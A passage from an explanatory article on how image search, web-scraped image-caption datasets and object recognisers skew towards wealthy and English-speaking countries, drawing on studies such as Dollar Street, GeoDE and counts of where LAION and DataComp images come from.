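The same document reports which languages the software detected on the pages behind the images. This gives a rough idea of how far a query in a given language reaches pages in that language:

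| Language of the query | Pages in that language | Pages in English |
|---|---|---|
| Turkish | 68% | 31% |
| French | 58% | 40% |
| Indonesian | 47% | 50% |
| Uzbek | 19% | 60% |
| Cebuano (Philippines) | 2% | 83% |

For a language with few websites, changing the query language may change the pictures less than the mixture formula suggests, because many of them still come from English pages. Hewitt and colleagues dealt with this by keeping an image only if the expected language was among the three most likely ones on its page. On average, about 42% of the images passed. The filter still lets through images from pages that are mostly in English.

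They then asked online workers whether the pictures fitted the words. The workers accepted 85% of the English pictures, 72% of the French, 66% of the Indonesian and 60% of the Uzbek. These figures may partly reflect the workers' expectations, because they saw the English translation, not the original word. Someone who doesn't recognise the Uzbek version of a thing could reject a good photograph of it.

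The translation test covered 32 of the languages. For each foreign word, the software ranked thousands of English words by AvgMax, and Hewitt and colleagues checked whether the correct translation was in the top ten.

| Languages | Nouns | Adjectives | Adverbs | Verbs | All words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 with plentiful online text | 41% | 20% | 10% | 6% | 29% |
| 20 with less | 20% | 9% | 5% | 3% | 16% |

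Spanish had the best overall result, at 42%, compared with 22% for Arabic, 16% for Hindi and 4% for Gujarati. These scores are not a reliable measure of cultural distance from the English-speaking world. Indonesian scored higher than Swedish (31% compared with 28%), even though the software had slightly more English words to choose from for Indonesian. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that image search is worse in some languages and that Google indexes fewer websites in those languages. They did not test for cultural differences.

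They disagree with Hartmann and Søgaard's conclusion that pictures can translate only simple nouns. They found that accuracy falls gradually as words become more abstract. They trained a model to predict from a word's pictures how concrete people would judge it to be. For the most concrete quarter of words, accuracy rose to 47% in the first group of languages and 33% in the second. For the abstract Indonesian word *konsep*, the correct translation, "concept", ranked 3,465th. Both studies found that nouns do best and verbs do badly, so the dispute is partly about where to set the cutoff between words that pictures can translate and words they can't.

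### Matches without shared photographs

Google has used its own search records for a similar purpose. *Learning Multilingual Word Embeddings Using Image-Text Data* (Singhal, Raman and ten Cate, 2019) used 3 billion query-image pairs from Google Images, with queries in about 130 languages. The researchers trained a model to give each query an embedding close to those of its images, much as developers train contrastive image-text models on captions. Words that bring up similar pictures therefore get similar embeddings, whatever their language.

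The model's similarity scores had a correlation of 0.82 with people's ratings of how close in meaning two words from different languages are, slightly better than the 0.79 of a leading text-based method. This test covered only English, Spanish, German and French, so it is weak evidence of how well the model works for the other languages in the data.

They also trained a version without the pictures, using only data on which queries led to the same image. Its correlation was 0.08, compared with 0.79 for an otherwise similar model that used the pictures. The first figure rose to 0.28 when they kept only images that had come up in at least two languages. Different photographs of the same kind of thing connect words in different languages much more strongly than identical photographs do, which fits the search audits.

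Correct matches limit the skew between languages, at least for concrete nouns in languages with good image search. When *fiets* matches "bicycle", its pictures are closer to those for "bicycle" than to those for any other word on the list, so the results in the two languages can't be completely different. A longer list makes this a stricter test. Hewitt and colleagues also tried ten languages with 263,102 English candidates, many of them close in meaning, and the right noun was still in the top ten 24% of the time.

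### How a match can hide different scenes

AvgMax can match a word to its correct translation even when the pictures for the two words are skewed differently, because it ignores proportions. In the invented example used earlier for the mixture formula, 50% of the pictures for language A and 15% of those for language B showed timber houses. With 100 pictures from each, all 85 of language B's non-timber houses can have a good match among language A's 50, because the same picture can be the best match any number of times. The score could be almost as high as if the shares were equal, even though searchers in the two languages would get quite different ideas of a typical house.

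The embeddings also help to hide differences. They come from a network trained to name the main object in a picture, so it learned to recognise a house against any background. If searches in both languages mostly return pictures from the same few countries, the two sets will match very closely but misrepresent the world's houses.

A later method could get around the first problem. In *Utilizing Language-Image Pretraining for Efficient and Robust Bilingual Word Alignment*, Dinh, Sohn and colleagues (2022) run the same fixed set of pictures through a separate CLIP model for each language. Each word gets a "fingerprint", a list of how well it fits each picture. The fingerprints of "tiger shark" and the French *requin* are very similar. "Philosophy" fits every picture about equally, so the method uses text embeddings to translate less visual words. Dinh and colleagues did not try the method with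 photographs of houses from many countries, but doing so could show which ones each model matches most closely to "house" or *casa*.

### Whether culture explains the failures

A failed match is even harder to interpret, because the word may be abstract or have several meanings, the search results may be poor, or speakers of the two languages may picture the thing differently. In *Cultural and Geographical Influences on Image Translatability of Words across Languages*, Khani, Rasooli and colleagues looked for such differences between speakers in the Massively Multilingual Image Dataset. They compared 19 language pairs, calling two languages culturally related if their speakers shared a language family, main ethnic group or main religion.

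For each word and its translation, software sorted the combined pictures into two groups by appearance. The more the two languages were mixed within each group, the more alike the two words' pictures were. A pair counted as translatable if its pictures were mixed enough and each word's own pictures were similar enough to one another.

| Language | Partner that did better | Partner that did worse |
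|---|---|---|
| Afrikaans | Dutch, 39% | Swahili, 25% |
| Azerbaijani | Turkish, 31% | Russian, 17% |
| Finnish | Hungarian, 29% | Norwegian, 17% |
| Urdu | Arabic, 39% | Hindi, 12% |

Khani and colleagues conclude that shared culture matters more than geographic closeness. The Afrikaans result supports this, but the others are less convincing. Finnish and Hungarian are distantly related languages, while Finland and Norway are neighbours with a shared Lutheran tradition and similar ways of living. Urdu is also linguistically much closer to Hindi than to Arabic. The cut-offs are shaky too. The one for mixing came from just ten random word pairs per language pair, so an unlucky draw could change the result for thousands of words.

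The best example is "park". The Afrikaans and Dutch pictures show Western-style parks, while those for the Swahili *hifadhi* look more like a wildlife reserve. This may be a real cultural difference, but *hifadhi* is also the word in the Swahili name for Serengeti National Park, so the difference may come from the translation. "Dance" is a clearer case of ambiguity, since the Swahili *kucheza* also means "to play".

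Comparing drawings avoids the need for a search engine. *Billions of Sketches Reveal Hidden Cultural Variation in Human Concepts* (Pera, Martino and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2.6 billion sketches of 344 things from an online game with players in 236 countries and territories. Players drew most things in a few common forms, such as a whole pizza or a slice. Grouping countries by how similarly their players drew produced largely regional groups, such as South America or the English-speaking countries. The similarity of countries' drawings matched the similarity of their answers to a worldwide survey of values 32% more closely than the similarity of their words did.

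This is better evidence that people in different places picture the same thing differently, because no website or ranking system chose the drawings. The drawings are still only indirect evidence about photographs of houses and weddings. Players had 20 seconds for each sketch, 41% of the sketches came from the United States, and a quick outline of a house rarely shows what its walls are made of.

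## Counting where dataset images come from

Researchers can measure the mixture formula's country weights more directly for a training dataset than for a search engine, because the makers of several large datasets have published their lists of images and captions. But few of the images come with a record of the country they show.

### ImageNet and Open Images

In *No Classification without Representation* (2017), Shankar, Halpern and colleagues counted images by country in ImageNet and in Open Images, a collection of about 9 million links to freely licensed pictures. They inferred each picture's country from text and other context, and from information about its web address. This gave a country for about 2 million (22%) of the Open Images pictures and for a smaller share of ImageNet's 14 million.

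| | Located ImageNet pictures | Located Open Images pictures | World's people (2022) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 45% | 32% | 4% |
| China | 1% | 1% | 18% |
| India | 2.1% | 2% | 18% |

Six countries, all in North America or Europe, supplied 60% of the pictures in Open Images whose location was known. ImageNet's makers ran some of their searches in Chinese, but this evidently brought in few pictures from China, or few that could be traced there.

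Shankar and colleagues accepted that the located pictures might not be typical, but thought this was unlikely to change the broad pattern. A rough calculation for Open Images supports them. For India's share of the whole collection to match its share of the world's people, more than one in five of the 7 million unlocated pictures would have to be from India, compared with one in fifty of the located ones.

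### Reading the country from the caption

Scraped collections of images and captions have since grown far larger than ImageNet. *Where Do Images Come From?* (Basu, Bahl and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed count of where their images come from, using three datasets with English captions. Re-LAION2B-en is the English part of a cleaned-up version of LAION-5B, which developers used to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. DataComp1B, like Re-LAION, comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Google gathered the third, Conceptual Captions 12M, with its own crawlers.

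The researchers chose 20 things found almost everywhere: house, apartment, bedroom, kitchen, toilet, living room, office, hotel, shop, mountain, hill, lake, beach, island, valley, car, road, jewelry, wedding dress and flag. For each one, they took up to a million image-caption pairs per dataset with the word in the caption.

One of the captions is "Four Bedroom House In Ntinda For Rent". Google's language model Gemini 2.5 Flash first picks out the place name, Ntinda. Software then finds the ten closest matches in GeoNames, a database of places and their countries. Gemini uses the caption and these matches to identify the country, which here should be Uganda. Finally, an image classifier checks that the picture shows a house, since a caption that mentions a house may belong to a photograph of its residents.

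The language model is needed because place names are ambiguous. "Buffalo" can be a city or an animal, and there is a Cambridge in England and another in Massachusetts. Basu and colleagues tested several methods on about 57,000 captions into which they had inserted known places. When software looked for words that matched the database, 24% of the countries it named were right. Using Gemini with the database raised this to 97%.

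On 5,000 real captions that the researchers had labelled by hand, 91% of the countries the method named were right, and it found 93% of those it should have found. They also tried it on 1,665 Wikipedia sentences about places in ten countries with small economies, including Botswana, Tajikistan and Yemen, where the figures were 95% and 91%. This check matters because a method that missed places in poorer countries would make a dataset look skewed even if it weren't.

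Three online workers labelled each of about 600 pictures per word to train the image classifier. It scored 0.88 on a measure that combines false positives and false negatives, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.69 for CLIP without this training. Basu and colleagues also considered identifying the country from the picture alone, but the better of two photo-locating models they tried on all 20 things identified the correct country for only 40% of houses and 20% of kitchens.

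### The English captions

Across the three datasets, the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada supply 48.0% of the located pictures. South America supplies 1.8% and Africa 3.8%, although they have about 5% and 18% of the world's people. The top 15 countries in each dataset supply 77.2% of the located pictures in Re-LAION, 74.0% in DataComp and 70.8% in Conceptual Captions, and 12 of those countries are the same in all three. The skew is therefore not specific to one dataset, though Re-LAION and DataComp were likely to have similar results because they share a source.

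The number of pictures from a country has a correlation of 0.82 with its GDP, the total size of its economy. In Re-LAION the correlation is much weaker for population (0.26), GDP per person (0.22) and the number of internet users (0.34). Advertising may explain the link with GDP, though a correlation can't show the cause. Many captions are advertisements, such as "Kitchen Countertop Suppliers Calgary", and a large economy has more shops, hotels and letting agents with websites. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024), a study of how DataComp's makers filtered their data, found that online shops were among the most common kinds of website in the unfiltered pool.

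Filtering image-caption pairs adds some skew of its own. The makers of LAION and DataComp used CLIP to compare each image with its caption, and discarded pairs whose embeddings were not similar enough. *Who's in and who's out?* repeated this step on 12.8 million pairs, keeping the best-scoring 30%. In a sample of the pool, 35.5% of captions were in English, and 48% of those passed, so English should make up about 57% of the remaining captions. Pairs from websites with non-Western country domains tended to pass less often than pairs from Western ones. CLIP was trained on English captions, so it may give an accurate Hindi caption a low score.

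The same study located the servers hosting the images and found that most were in the United States. A server's location is a poor guide to where a picture was taken, because a hotel in Nairobi can store its photos on an American server.

### Spanish, Greek, Japanese and Hindi captions

Basu and colleagues repeated the count for captions in four other languages from Re-LAION, with up to 100,000 pairs per word.

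| Captions in Re-LAION | North America | South America | Europe | Asia | Africa | Oceania |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 42.8% | 1.6% | 30.8% | 16.7% | 3.7% | 4.4% |
| Spanish | 18.0% | 26.4% | 40.9% | 11.0% | 2.3% | 1.3% |
| Greek | 20.2% | 3.6% | 47.4% | 21.6% | 3.8% | 3.4% |
| Japanese | 14.7% | 1.4% | 10.3% | 70.4% | 1.7% | 1.5% |
| Hindi | 2.8% | 0.2% | 3.0% | 92.6% | 1.0% | 0.3% |

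These are the country weights from the mixture formula, grouped by continent, for a dataset instead of a search engine. As in the search audits, the images for each language come mainly from places where people speak it. South America's share is about 16 times as high for Spanish captions as for English ones. Europe still has the largest share for Spanish captions, even though far more Spanish speakers live in the Americas.

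By a rough estimate from the table, if 14% of the located pictures had Spanish captions and the rest had English ones, South America's share would rise to about 5%, in line with its population. Africa's share would fall slightly, from 3.7% to 3.5%. None of the four languages is widely spoken in Africa, and none would raise its share much.

The Hindi figures rest on little data. The researchers left out any term with fewer than 1,000 captions in a language, and only five of the 20 terms qualified in Hindi: house, hotel, bedroom, apartment and road. There were too few Hindi captions for "wedding dress", "kitchen" or "car".

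### Working through "house"

In Re-LAION, 37.1% of the captions for "house" are underspecified, meaning that they contain no clue to the country. The share is 49.3% in DataComp and 61.3% in Conceptual Captions. For "kitchen" in Re-LAION, it is 83.0%. The share for "house" is probably lower because many of its captions come from property listings, which have to include a location. One example advertises a four-bedroom detached house for sale in Rochester. This could be Rochester in Kent or the larger one in New York State, but the wording sounds British.

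"House" is the only one of the 20 things with a weak link to GDP, at 0.28, but poorer countries still supply few of the images. Fifteen countries supply 89.8% of the located houses in Re-LAION, which is more than the average for all 20 things, while Africa supplies 2.8% and South America 0.5%. Europe supplies 60.8% and North America only 22.0%, which is unusual because North America leads for 13 of the 20 things. A few large European property websites could cause this, since each might list more houses than all the websites of a poorer country combined.

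Basu and colleagues compared each country's share of the house pictures with its share of the world's households. They adapted a rule from *Geographical Erasure in Language Generation* (Schwöbel, Golebiowski and colleagues, 2023), a study of how often language models complete "I live in" with each country's name. A country is over-represented if its share of the pictures is at least 1.5 times its share of households, and under-represented if its share of the pictures is less than two-thirds of its share of households.

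For example, a country with 6% of the world's households is under-represented if it has less than 4% of a dataset's house pictures (6 / 1.5) and over-represented if it has 9% or more (6 × 1.5). Anything in between counts as roughly proportionate. By this rule, 47.5% of countries are under-represented in Re-LAION, 14.5% are over-represented, and 38% are roughly proportionate. In DataComp, 38.8% are under-represented and 19.9% are over-represented.

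The cutoff is a matter of judgement. Schwöbel and colleagues used 3 instead of 1.5, which would lower the threshold in the example from 4% to 2%. They chose 3 because it brought their measure close to a standard mathematical one, and they noted that an American guideline on fair hiring would imply 1.25.

The rule also gives every country equal weight regardless of population, so Tuvalu counts as much as India. And because the shares add up to 100%, a single country can push all the others below the cutoff. If one country has 5% of the world's houses but 40% of the pictures, the others have 95% of the houses and 60% of the pictures. Even if those pictures were split in proportion to houses, each of the other countries would have only 0.63 of its fair share, below the cutoff of 0.67. A high count of under-represented countries may therefore result from a few countries having far too many pictures,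 rather than from separate causes in each under-represented country.

Households are a sensible reference for houses, but some of the other references are much weaker. For mountains, the researchers used each country's average elevation, which ignores the country's size. By that standard, Lesotho should have more mountain pictures than the United States. Mountains have the highest share of under-represented countries, at 56.2%, possibly in part because of this reference. For jewelry, the researchers used exports, and 70.8% of countries came out as over-represented. The averages over the eight things they could check (33.8% of countries under-represented and 32.4% over-represented) include results from both good and poor references.

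### Why more pictures can mean less variety

A country may have many pictures in a dataset but little variety among them. Basu and colleagues measured variety with the Vendi score, which estimates how many different pictures a set effectively contains. A set of 100 copies of one picture scores 1, a set with 50 copies each of two completely unrelated pictures scores 2, and a set of 100 completely unrelated pictures scores 100.

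To calculate the score, software turns each of the n pictures into an embedding and puts the similarities between all pairs into a grid. It divides every entry by n and finds the grid's eigenvalues, which show how the set splits into groups of similar pictures. If these are λ₁ to λₙ, the score is exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ). In the example with two pictures, the eigenvalues are 0.5, 0.5 and 98 zeros, so the score is 2.

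Re-LAION has 715 pictures of roads identified as being in Norway and 274 of roads identified as being in Mexico. The Mexican set is smaller but more varied, with a variety score of 13.98 compared with 8.82 for the Norwegian set. The Norwegian captions are mostly about mountains, bridges and scenic views. The Mexican captions cover a wider range of subjects, including the police and migrants, and the Mexican pictures more often show people and cars.

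The Mexican pictures aren't necessarily the better record, though. Many of them look like news photos, while the Norwegian ones look like photos from a tourist brochure, and the pictures may not show what an ordinary road looks like in either country.

Countries with more pictures usually have more varied ones. In Re-LAION, the correlation between the number of pictures and their variety averages 0.54, but it ranges from 0.93 for valleys to 0.25 for apartments, and is 0.28 for houses. Collecting more pictures of houses from the same websites may therefore add little variety.

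### Who took the pictures

Even a country with many pictures in a dataset may appear mainly as visitors see it. In *REVISE*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2020) describe a tool for finding biases in image datasets and apply it to YFCC100M, a collection of about 100 million photographs and videos from Flickr. The images come from 196 countries, and the researchers estimate that visitors took most of the pictures in about 47% of them, especially in developing regions.

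They made this estimate by using software to detect the language of the text with each picture and compare it with the country's national languages. They also used the content of the tags to sort pictures into those by locals, by tourists and by people of unknown origin. Wang and colleagues call this an imperfect proxy. A Moroccan who writes in French, which is not an official language there, may be counted as a visitor, and a British tourist who writes in English in Kenya may be counted as a local.

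Naggita, LaChance and Xiang (2023), in *Flickr Africa*, used the home location in each photographer's Flickr profile instead. They searched Flickr for the names of every African country and of four European countries with populations similar to those of African ones, and analysed pictures with a geotag, a record of the coordinates. The geotags were essential because the searches also returned pictures from other countries. Only 5% of the geotagged pictures from a search for "Chad" were from Chad, while 55% were from the United States, where Chad is a man's name.

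Switzerland had 129,518 geotagged pictures and Sierra Leone 7,303, about an eighteenth as many, although the two have nearly the same number of people. The researchers then took 2,000 pictures from each of the eight paired countries and compared the photographers' homes with the places in the pictures. They report the gap between locals and foreigners as a percentage difference, which converts to these shares for three of the pairs:

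| African country | Pictures by foreigners | European country | Pictures by foreigners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sierra Leone | 73% | Switzerland | 41% |
| Djibouti | 81% | Cyprus | 34% |
| Central African Republic | 79% | Finland | 34% |

The contrast is less clear in the full collection of geotagged pictures. Naggita and colleagues found that foreigners had taken about 81% of those from Sierra Leone and about 58% of those from Switzerland, so locals no longer form a majority in Switzerland. Profiles are also an imperfect guide to who is local, because an emigrant who photographs a family wedding on a visit home counts as a foreigner.

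It is unclear whether visitors take different pictures from locals. Wang and colleagues used image models to look for differences between the two groups' pictures and found no notable ones. Naggita and colleagues had online workers answer six yes-or-no questions about the Flickr pictures, and the answers also showed few consistent differences between the African and European countries. About 90% of the pictures on both continents showed public places, and nearly 80% were outdoors. Such broad questions would miss many differences, including whether a photographer chose a beach resort or a bus station. But the answers do suggest that people on Flickr rarely photograph the inside of a home, so a dataset built from the site will contain few ordinary kitchens from anywhere, and very few from countries with only a few thousand pictures in total.

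### Captions without a country

The main weakness of counting by caption is that most captions give no location. The share without one is 55.1% in Re-LAION, 57.6% in DataComp, 58.0% in Conceptual Captions and 60.3% in the other four languages. It also varies greatly by subject, from 12.8% for islands to 85.9% for wedding dresses in Re-LAION. The apparent balance among located wedding-dress pictures, with about 30% each from Europe, Asia and North America, is therefore based on only one caption in seven.

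People in some countries probably name places more often than people in others, so leaving out the unlocated pictures would skew the count. Suppose two countries have 1,000 pictures each, and 60% of the captions include a place in the first country but 20% do in the second. The count would include 600 pictures from the first and 200 from the second, a split of 75% to 25%, when the true split is even.

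It is hard to tell which way this biases the count. People may name a place mainly when it is notable, so an American who photographs her own kitchen might write only "our new kitchen", while a traveller in Morocco writes "kitchen in Marrakesh". In that case, the true share of American pictures is even higher than the counted share. But a letting agent in Toulouse or Kampala has to name the town, so the count will overstate the share of pictures from countries with many such agents online.

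A caption can also name a country the picture doesn't show. Basu and colleagues give "Wooden Framed HOME American Flag" as an example of a located caption, but that flag could be in any country. A caption for jewelry or a wedding dress may name the country of the seller or the factory. Jewelry and wedding dresses also have few located captions, so a small number of shops could have a large effect on the counts.

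Translation may also have introduced errors, because the researchers used software to translate the Spanish, Greek, Japanese and Hindi captions into English before looking for places. The Spanish name of the Bolivian city La Paz means "peace", and a translator that took it literally would remove the only clue to the country. Such errors could well affect the smaller shares in the table of languages, but they are unlikely to explain why 92.6% of the located Hindi pictures come from Asia.

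### Choosing a fair share

A country's fair share of house pictures depends on whether it is based on population or households. India and China have almost the same population, so by that standard they should have about the same number of pictures. But Indian households are larger, and China has about 1.6 times as many households, so by household count it should have about 1.6 times as many pictures.

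Since the pictures come from the web, a country's share of internet users is arguably the proper reference. *Almost three-quarters of the population are online* (2025), from ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, puts internet use at 36% in Africa and at 88–93% in Europe, the Americas and the former Soviet states. It counts the countries of North Africa with the Arab states, where the figure is 70%. By these figures, Africa has roughly a tenth of the world's internet users. Its 3.8% of the located pictures is about two-fifths of its share of internet users and about a fifth of its share of the world's population. Africa is under-represented by the 1.5-fold rule either way, so low internet use explains only part of the gap.

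Schwöbel and colleagues chose English speakers because the language models they studied had learned from English text. *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP* (2026) explains that this choice assumes a model should give "I live in India" a probability of 10% if 10% of the world's English speakers are Indian. The standard seems reasonable for a collection of English captions, and language models are still skewed when measured against it. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, gave "I live in Canada" nine times the probability of "I live in Pakistan", although Pakistan has almost four times as many English speakers. But the standard would also mean that countries with few English speakers should have few pictures, even though a photograph of a house in Brazil is no less useful than one of a house in an English-speaking country.

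Countries' shares of the world's internet users are a good reference for judging whether a dataset fairly samples what people could have put online. Their shares of households are better for judging whether it shows the world's houses. Neither can be used to work out how many pictures a model needs. Wang and colleagues describe a similar choice for objects, where some dataset makers try to match how common things are in the world and others collect about the same number of each. In a proportional dataset of 10,000 houses, a country with 0.1% of the world's households would have ten pictures, which is a fair share but probably too few for a model to learn what its houses look like.

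## Testing recognisers on photographs from many countries

A shortage of Indian pictures in a training dataset matters for only some of the things a recogniser has to name. Bicycles look much the same in Hyderabad and Houston, but bridegrooms usually look different. To find out where the shortage causes mistakes, researchers test trained recognisers on photographs of the same kinds of things from different places and compare the results.

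### The bridegroom test

In 2017, Shankar and colleagues tested two recognisers, one trained on ImageNet and the other on Open Images. They asked online workers in Hyderabad to search the web for pictures that matched certain labels and came from a community the workers identified with. The workers struggled with a few American labels, such as "infielder" (a baseball position) and "Captain America". Spot checks suggested that the pictures for "bridegroom" showed Indian traditions.

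Both recognisers gave the label "bridegroom" a much lower probability for these pictures than for bridegrooms in the datasets' own test images. The one trained on ImageNet often labelled the Hyderabad pictures "chain mail", a kind of armour, and its other wrong labels included "cloth", "academic gown" and "vestment". The researchers found that the face influenced it most in every picture they checked, even though most of the wrong labels were names for things people wear. This is odd if the errors arose because its training images rarely showed grooms in embroidered clothes, which is the obvious explanation.

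Another test used web pictures from 15 countries. The recogniser trained on Open Images gave high scores to most pictures of American bridegrooms, but its scores for those from Ethiopia and Pakistan ranged from high to low. For some other labels, the scores were similar in every country.

Shankar and colleagues plotted probabilities instead of reporting the percentage of correct answers, so the test doesn't give the size of the gap. The test may also understate the gap. The Hyderabad workers used web search, and the researchers used a classifier to find relevant pictures from each country. Both methods rely partly on image recognition, so they would tend to miss the pictures that recognisers find hardest.

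### Dollar Street

In 2019, DeVries and colleagues tested recognisers on Dollar Street, a collection of photographs that a team of photographers took to show how families live on different incomes. The version they used covered 264 homes in 54 countries. Each photograph comes with the country and the family's monthly consumption in US dollars, adjusted for local prices. They excluded abstract categories such as "most loved item", leaving 20,455 photographs in 117 classes, including soap, stoves, toothbrushes and roofs.

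"Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?" tested commercial services from Microsoft, Clarifai, Google, Amazon and IBM, along with an open model trained on a public dataset from the Chinese company Tencent. Human annotators judged whether any of each system's top five guesses matched the Dollar Street label, so a system wasn't marked wrong for giving a synonym, such as "couch" for "sofa".

On average, accuracy was about 10 percentage points lower for photographs from homes with incomes below $50 a month than for those from homes with incomes above $3,500 a month. It was 15 to 20 points lower for photographs from Somalia or Burkina Faso than for those from the United States. All six systems did worse on photographs from poorer homes, and an internal Facebook system showed a similar pattern across countries.

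One photograph shows soap in a Nepalese home with an income of $288 a month. All six systems labelled it as food, with labels including bread, cheese and a burger. For soap in a British home with an income of $1,890 a month, the labels included "sink", "bathroom accessory" and "soap dispenser". DeVries and colleagues suggest that some things look different in poorer homes, while others appear in unexpected settings, such as a toothbrush in a home without a bathroom.

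All the annotators were in the United States. They saw each photograph with its correct label, so they didn't have to recognise unfamiliar objects, but they did have to decide which guesses were close enough. DeVries and colleagues looked at examples and thought that any bias was very small, but they did not repeat the work with annotators from other countries.

### GeoDE

The pictures in Dollar Street depend on which homes the photographers visited. For *GeoDE*, Ramaswamy, Lin and colleagues (2023) paid more than 4,500 people, through a company called Appen, to photograph things near them. The 61,940 photographs show 40 kinds of object and are spread roughly evenly over six regions. Most of the African pictures came from Egypt, Nigeria and South Africa, and most of those from the Americas came from Argentina, Colombia and Mexico.

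Contributors had to take new photographs with a mobile app, and Appen's staff checked every one. The object had to be well lit and fully visible, and fill at least a quarter of the picture. Each photograph cost $1.08, which covered the contributors' and checkers' pay but not the researchers' time. At that price, a collection the size of ImageNet would cost about $15 million.

Ramaswamy and colleagues tested CLIP by comparing the embedding of each photograph with the embeddings of the 40 object names and taking the closest name as CLIP's answer. They also tested a recogniser trained on ImageNet pictures, but left out two of the objects because they had no match in ImageNet.

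| Accuracy on GeoDE | Africa | East Asia | Southeast Asia | West Asia | Americas | Europe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 78.7% | 79.9% | 81.9% | 84.0% | 84.4% | 85.8% |
| ImageNet-trained recogniser | 62.7% | 63.3% | 67.3% | 69.4% | 68.6% | 69.9% |

Both recognisers did best on photographs from Europe and worst on those from Africa, with a gap of about 7 points. The differences for individual types of object were larger. CLIP recognised more than 88% of European fences but only about 60% of those from Africa and Southeast Asia. It recognised 95% of stoves from the Americas and 67% of those from East Asia.

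Some variation between regions would appear by chance. To measure how much, the researchers split each object's photographs into six random groups, 500 times, and compared accuracy between the groups. For 31 of the 40 objects, including "house", accuracy in at least one region fell outside the range for the random groups. Under a stricter test that allowed for the number of objects, this was true of 21 objects.

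CLIP's worst object was "dustbin", at 37.3%. This probably has little to do with geography, because "waste container" was another of the 40 names and the two overlap.

Contributors to GeoDE sent too few pictures of stoves until the researchers explained that they meant any electric, gas or induction cooking surface. That definition leaves out wood and charcoal fires, which are common in poorer homes. The contributors also found the work through a mobile app, so they are unlikely to be among the poorest people in their countries. GeoDE therefore probably covers a narrower range of living conditions than Dollar Street, although it allows a cleaner comparison between regions.

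### What makes a photograph hard to recognise

Gustafson, Richards and colleagues (2023), in *Pinpointing Why Object Recognition Performance Degrades Across Income Levels and Geographies*, looked for the visual causes of the errors. They took about 14,000 Dollar Street photographs and chose three typical examples for each class, usually those a standard recogniser had identified most confidently. Annotators compared each remaining photograph with these examples and marked how it differed, choosing from 16 factors such as colour, shape, background and lighting. They marked about three factors per photograph.

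Most factors were about equally common at every income level, but annotators marked texture for 10.2% of photographs from low-income homes and 2.0% of those from high-income homes. The classes that differed most between low-income and high-income homes were roofs, ceilings, diapers, radios and floors.

To connect the factors with mistakes, the researchers calculated an error ratio:

error ratio = (factor's share of the errors − factor's share of all photographs) / factor's share of all photographs

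Annotators marked texture 88% more often in photographs CLIP got wrong than in all photographs, a ratio of 0.88. The ratio was 0.76 for partly hidden objects and 0.73 for objects that looked smaller than in the examples. In low-income homes, errors were most strongly linked to texture, hidden objects and dark lighting. For sofas in Africa, the ratio for texture reached 7.2.

These results may help explain why the gap is smaller on GeoDE than on Dollar Street. GeoDE's rules excluded dark photographs and hidden or very small objects, which removed several of the conditions that cause recognisers the most trouble in photographs from poor homes.

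An error ratio doesn't prove that a factor caused the mistakes. The typical examples were also mostly photographs that a recogniser had labelled with high confidence, so a photograph that differs from them is likely to be harder for similar models. The evidence for texture is better, because a model trained to rely less on it recognised 29.3% of the low-income photographs marked for texture, compared with 25.2% for an ordinary version.

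Gustafson and colleagues also checked two simpler explanations. Accuracy had almost no correlation with image resolution and only a weak correlation with the number of training pictures for each class. The second result doesn't rule out geographic skew in the training data, because the number of sofa pictures doesn't show which countries they come from.

### When the label is in dispute

Another objection is that some correct outputs are counted as errors. Dollar Street often labels an object by what the family uses it for, so a photograph labelled "refrigerator" may show a pot that keeps food cool, and a recogniser that outputs "pot" is marked wrong. Such cases are likely to be more common in poor homes, where fewer families own the standard appliance, so they would make the income gap look larger.

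Gustafson and colleagues found that annotators disputed the label of 18.1% of the photographs. These annotators were all from Southeast Asia, so the researchers showed the disputed photographs to people on several continents. People from the region in the picture rejected the labels 49.1% of the time, slightly more often than people from elsewhere (46.8%), although they would have been expected to accept them more often if the labels reflected local knowledge. Among the disputed photographs, people rejected the label "refrigerators" 83.5% of the time but "homes" only 15.0%.

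Gustafson and colleagues conclude that regional differences in what words mean are not a major problem in Dollar Street. This is reasonable, but it doesn't settle the objection, because people from different regions may agree that a label is wrong. For example, a Nigerian and an American may agree that a clay pot isn't a refrigerator. If about half of the objections to labels are sound, roughly 9% of the photographs have a doubtful label. If most of the doubtful labels are on low-income photographs, they could affect a large share of them.

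In *Culture Affordance Atlas*, Nwatu, Bai and colleagues (2025) addressed the problem by describing objects by their function. An affordance is an action that an object makes possible. People sleep on beds, on woven charpais in Nepal and on straw mats in Malawi, all of which fit the description "an object that provides a place to sleep". Nwatu and colleagues used language models to write such a description for each of 270 Dollar Street topics and to name the object in each photograph. In a check by 21 people from seven countries, 90% of the descriptions suited the pictures.

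On average, 38.25% of Dollar Street labels didn't match the object in the photograph. One photograph from Malawi, labelled "toothpaste", shows charcoal, which the family uses to clean their teeth. AI models named the objects and judged the mismatches, so the figure probably includes some of the models' mistakes. The researchers corrected 1,458 names by hand.

The researchers then tested whether describing objects by their function helped CLIP find the right photographs. If Dollar Street has 50 photographs labelled "stove", the software takes the 50 that best match the prompt and counts how many have that label. With the ordinary labels, CLIP did better on richer homes. With the functional descriptions, the gap between richer and poorer homes shrank by a median of 6 percentage points. With SigLIP 2, a newer model from Google, it shrank by 11 points.

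Prompts that described only an object's function lowered overall accuracy. For example, when CLIP searched for an object that cleans dishes, it also returned plates and cutlery. Prompts that combined the name and the function, such as "A dishwasher that cleans dishes and utensils", improved results for poorer homes and made them only slightly worse for richer ones.

Part of the measured gap therefore depends on how the test labels objects, though the recogniser's answer for the Nepalese soap is wrong under either kind of label. The right label depends on the purpose. Clay pots are relevant to a researcher studying how families store food, but not to someone shopping for a refrigerator.

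A recogniser that has to choose from a fixed list of labels can't name an object that isn't on the list, however many photographs of it exist. Nwatu and colleagues took the 100 rarest objects in their atlas, such as the calabash, a container made from a gourd, and looked for them in the class lists of seven image datasets. ImageNet's 1,000 classes included eight of them, and 34 were not in any of the lists.

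*Uplifting Lower-Income Data* (2024) reports that naming a country or an income level in the prompt also improves results for photographs from poorer homes, but that translating the prompt does not close the gap. Translation may matter less here than in web search because multilingual image-text models give a word and its translation similar embeddings.

### Whether newer models have closed the gap

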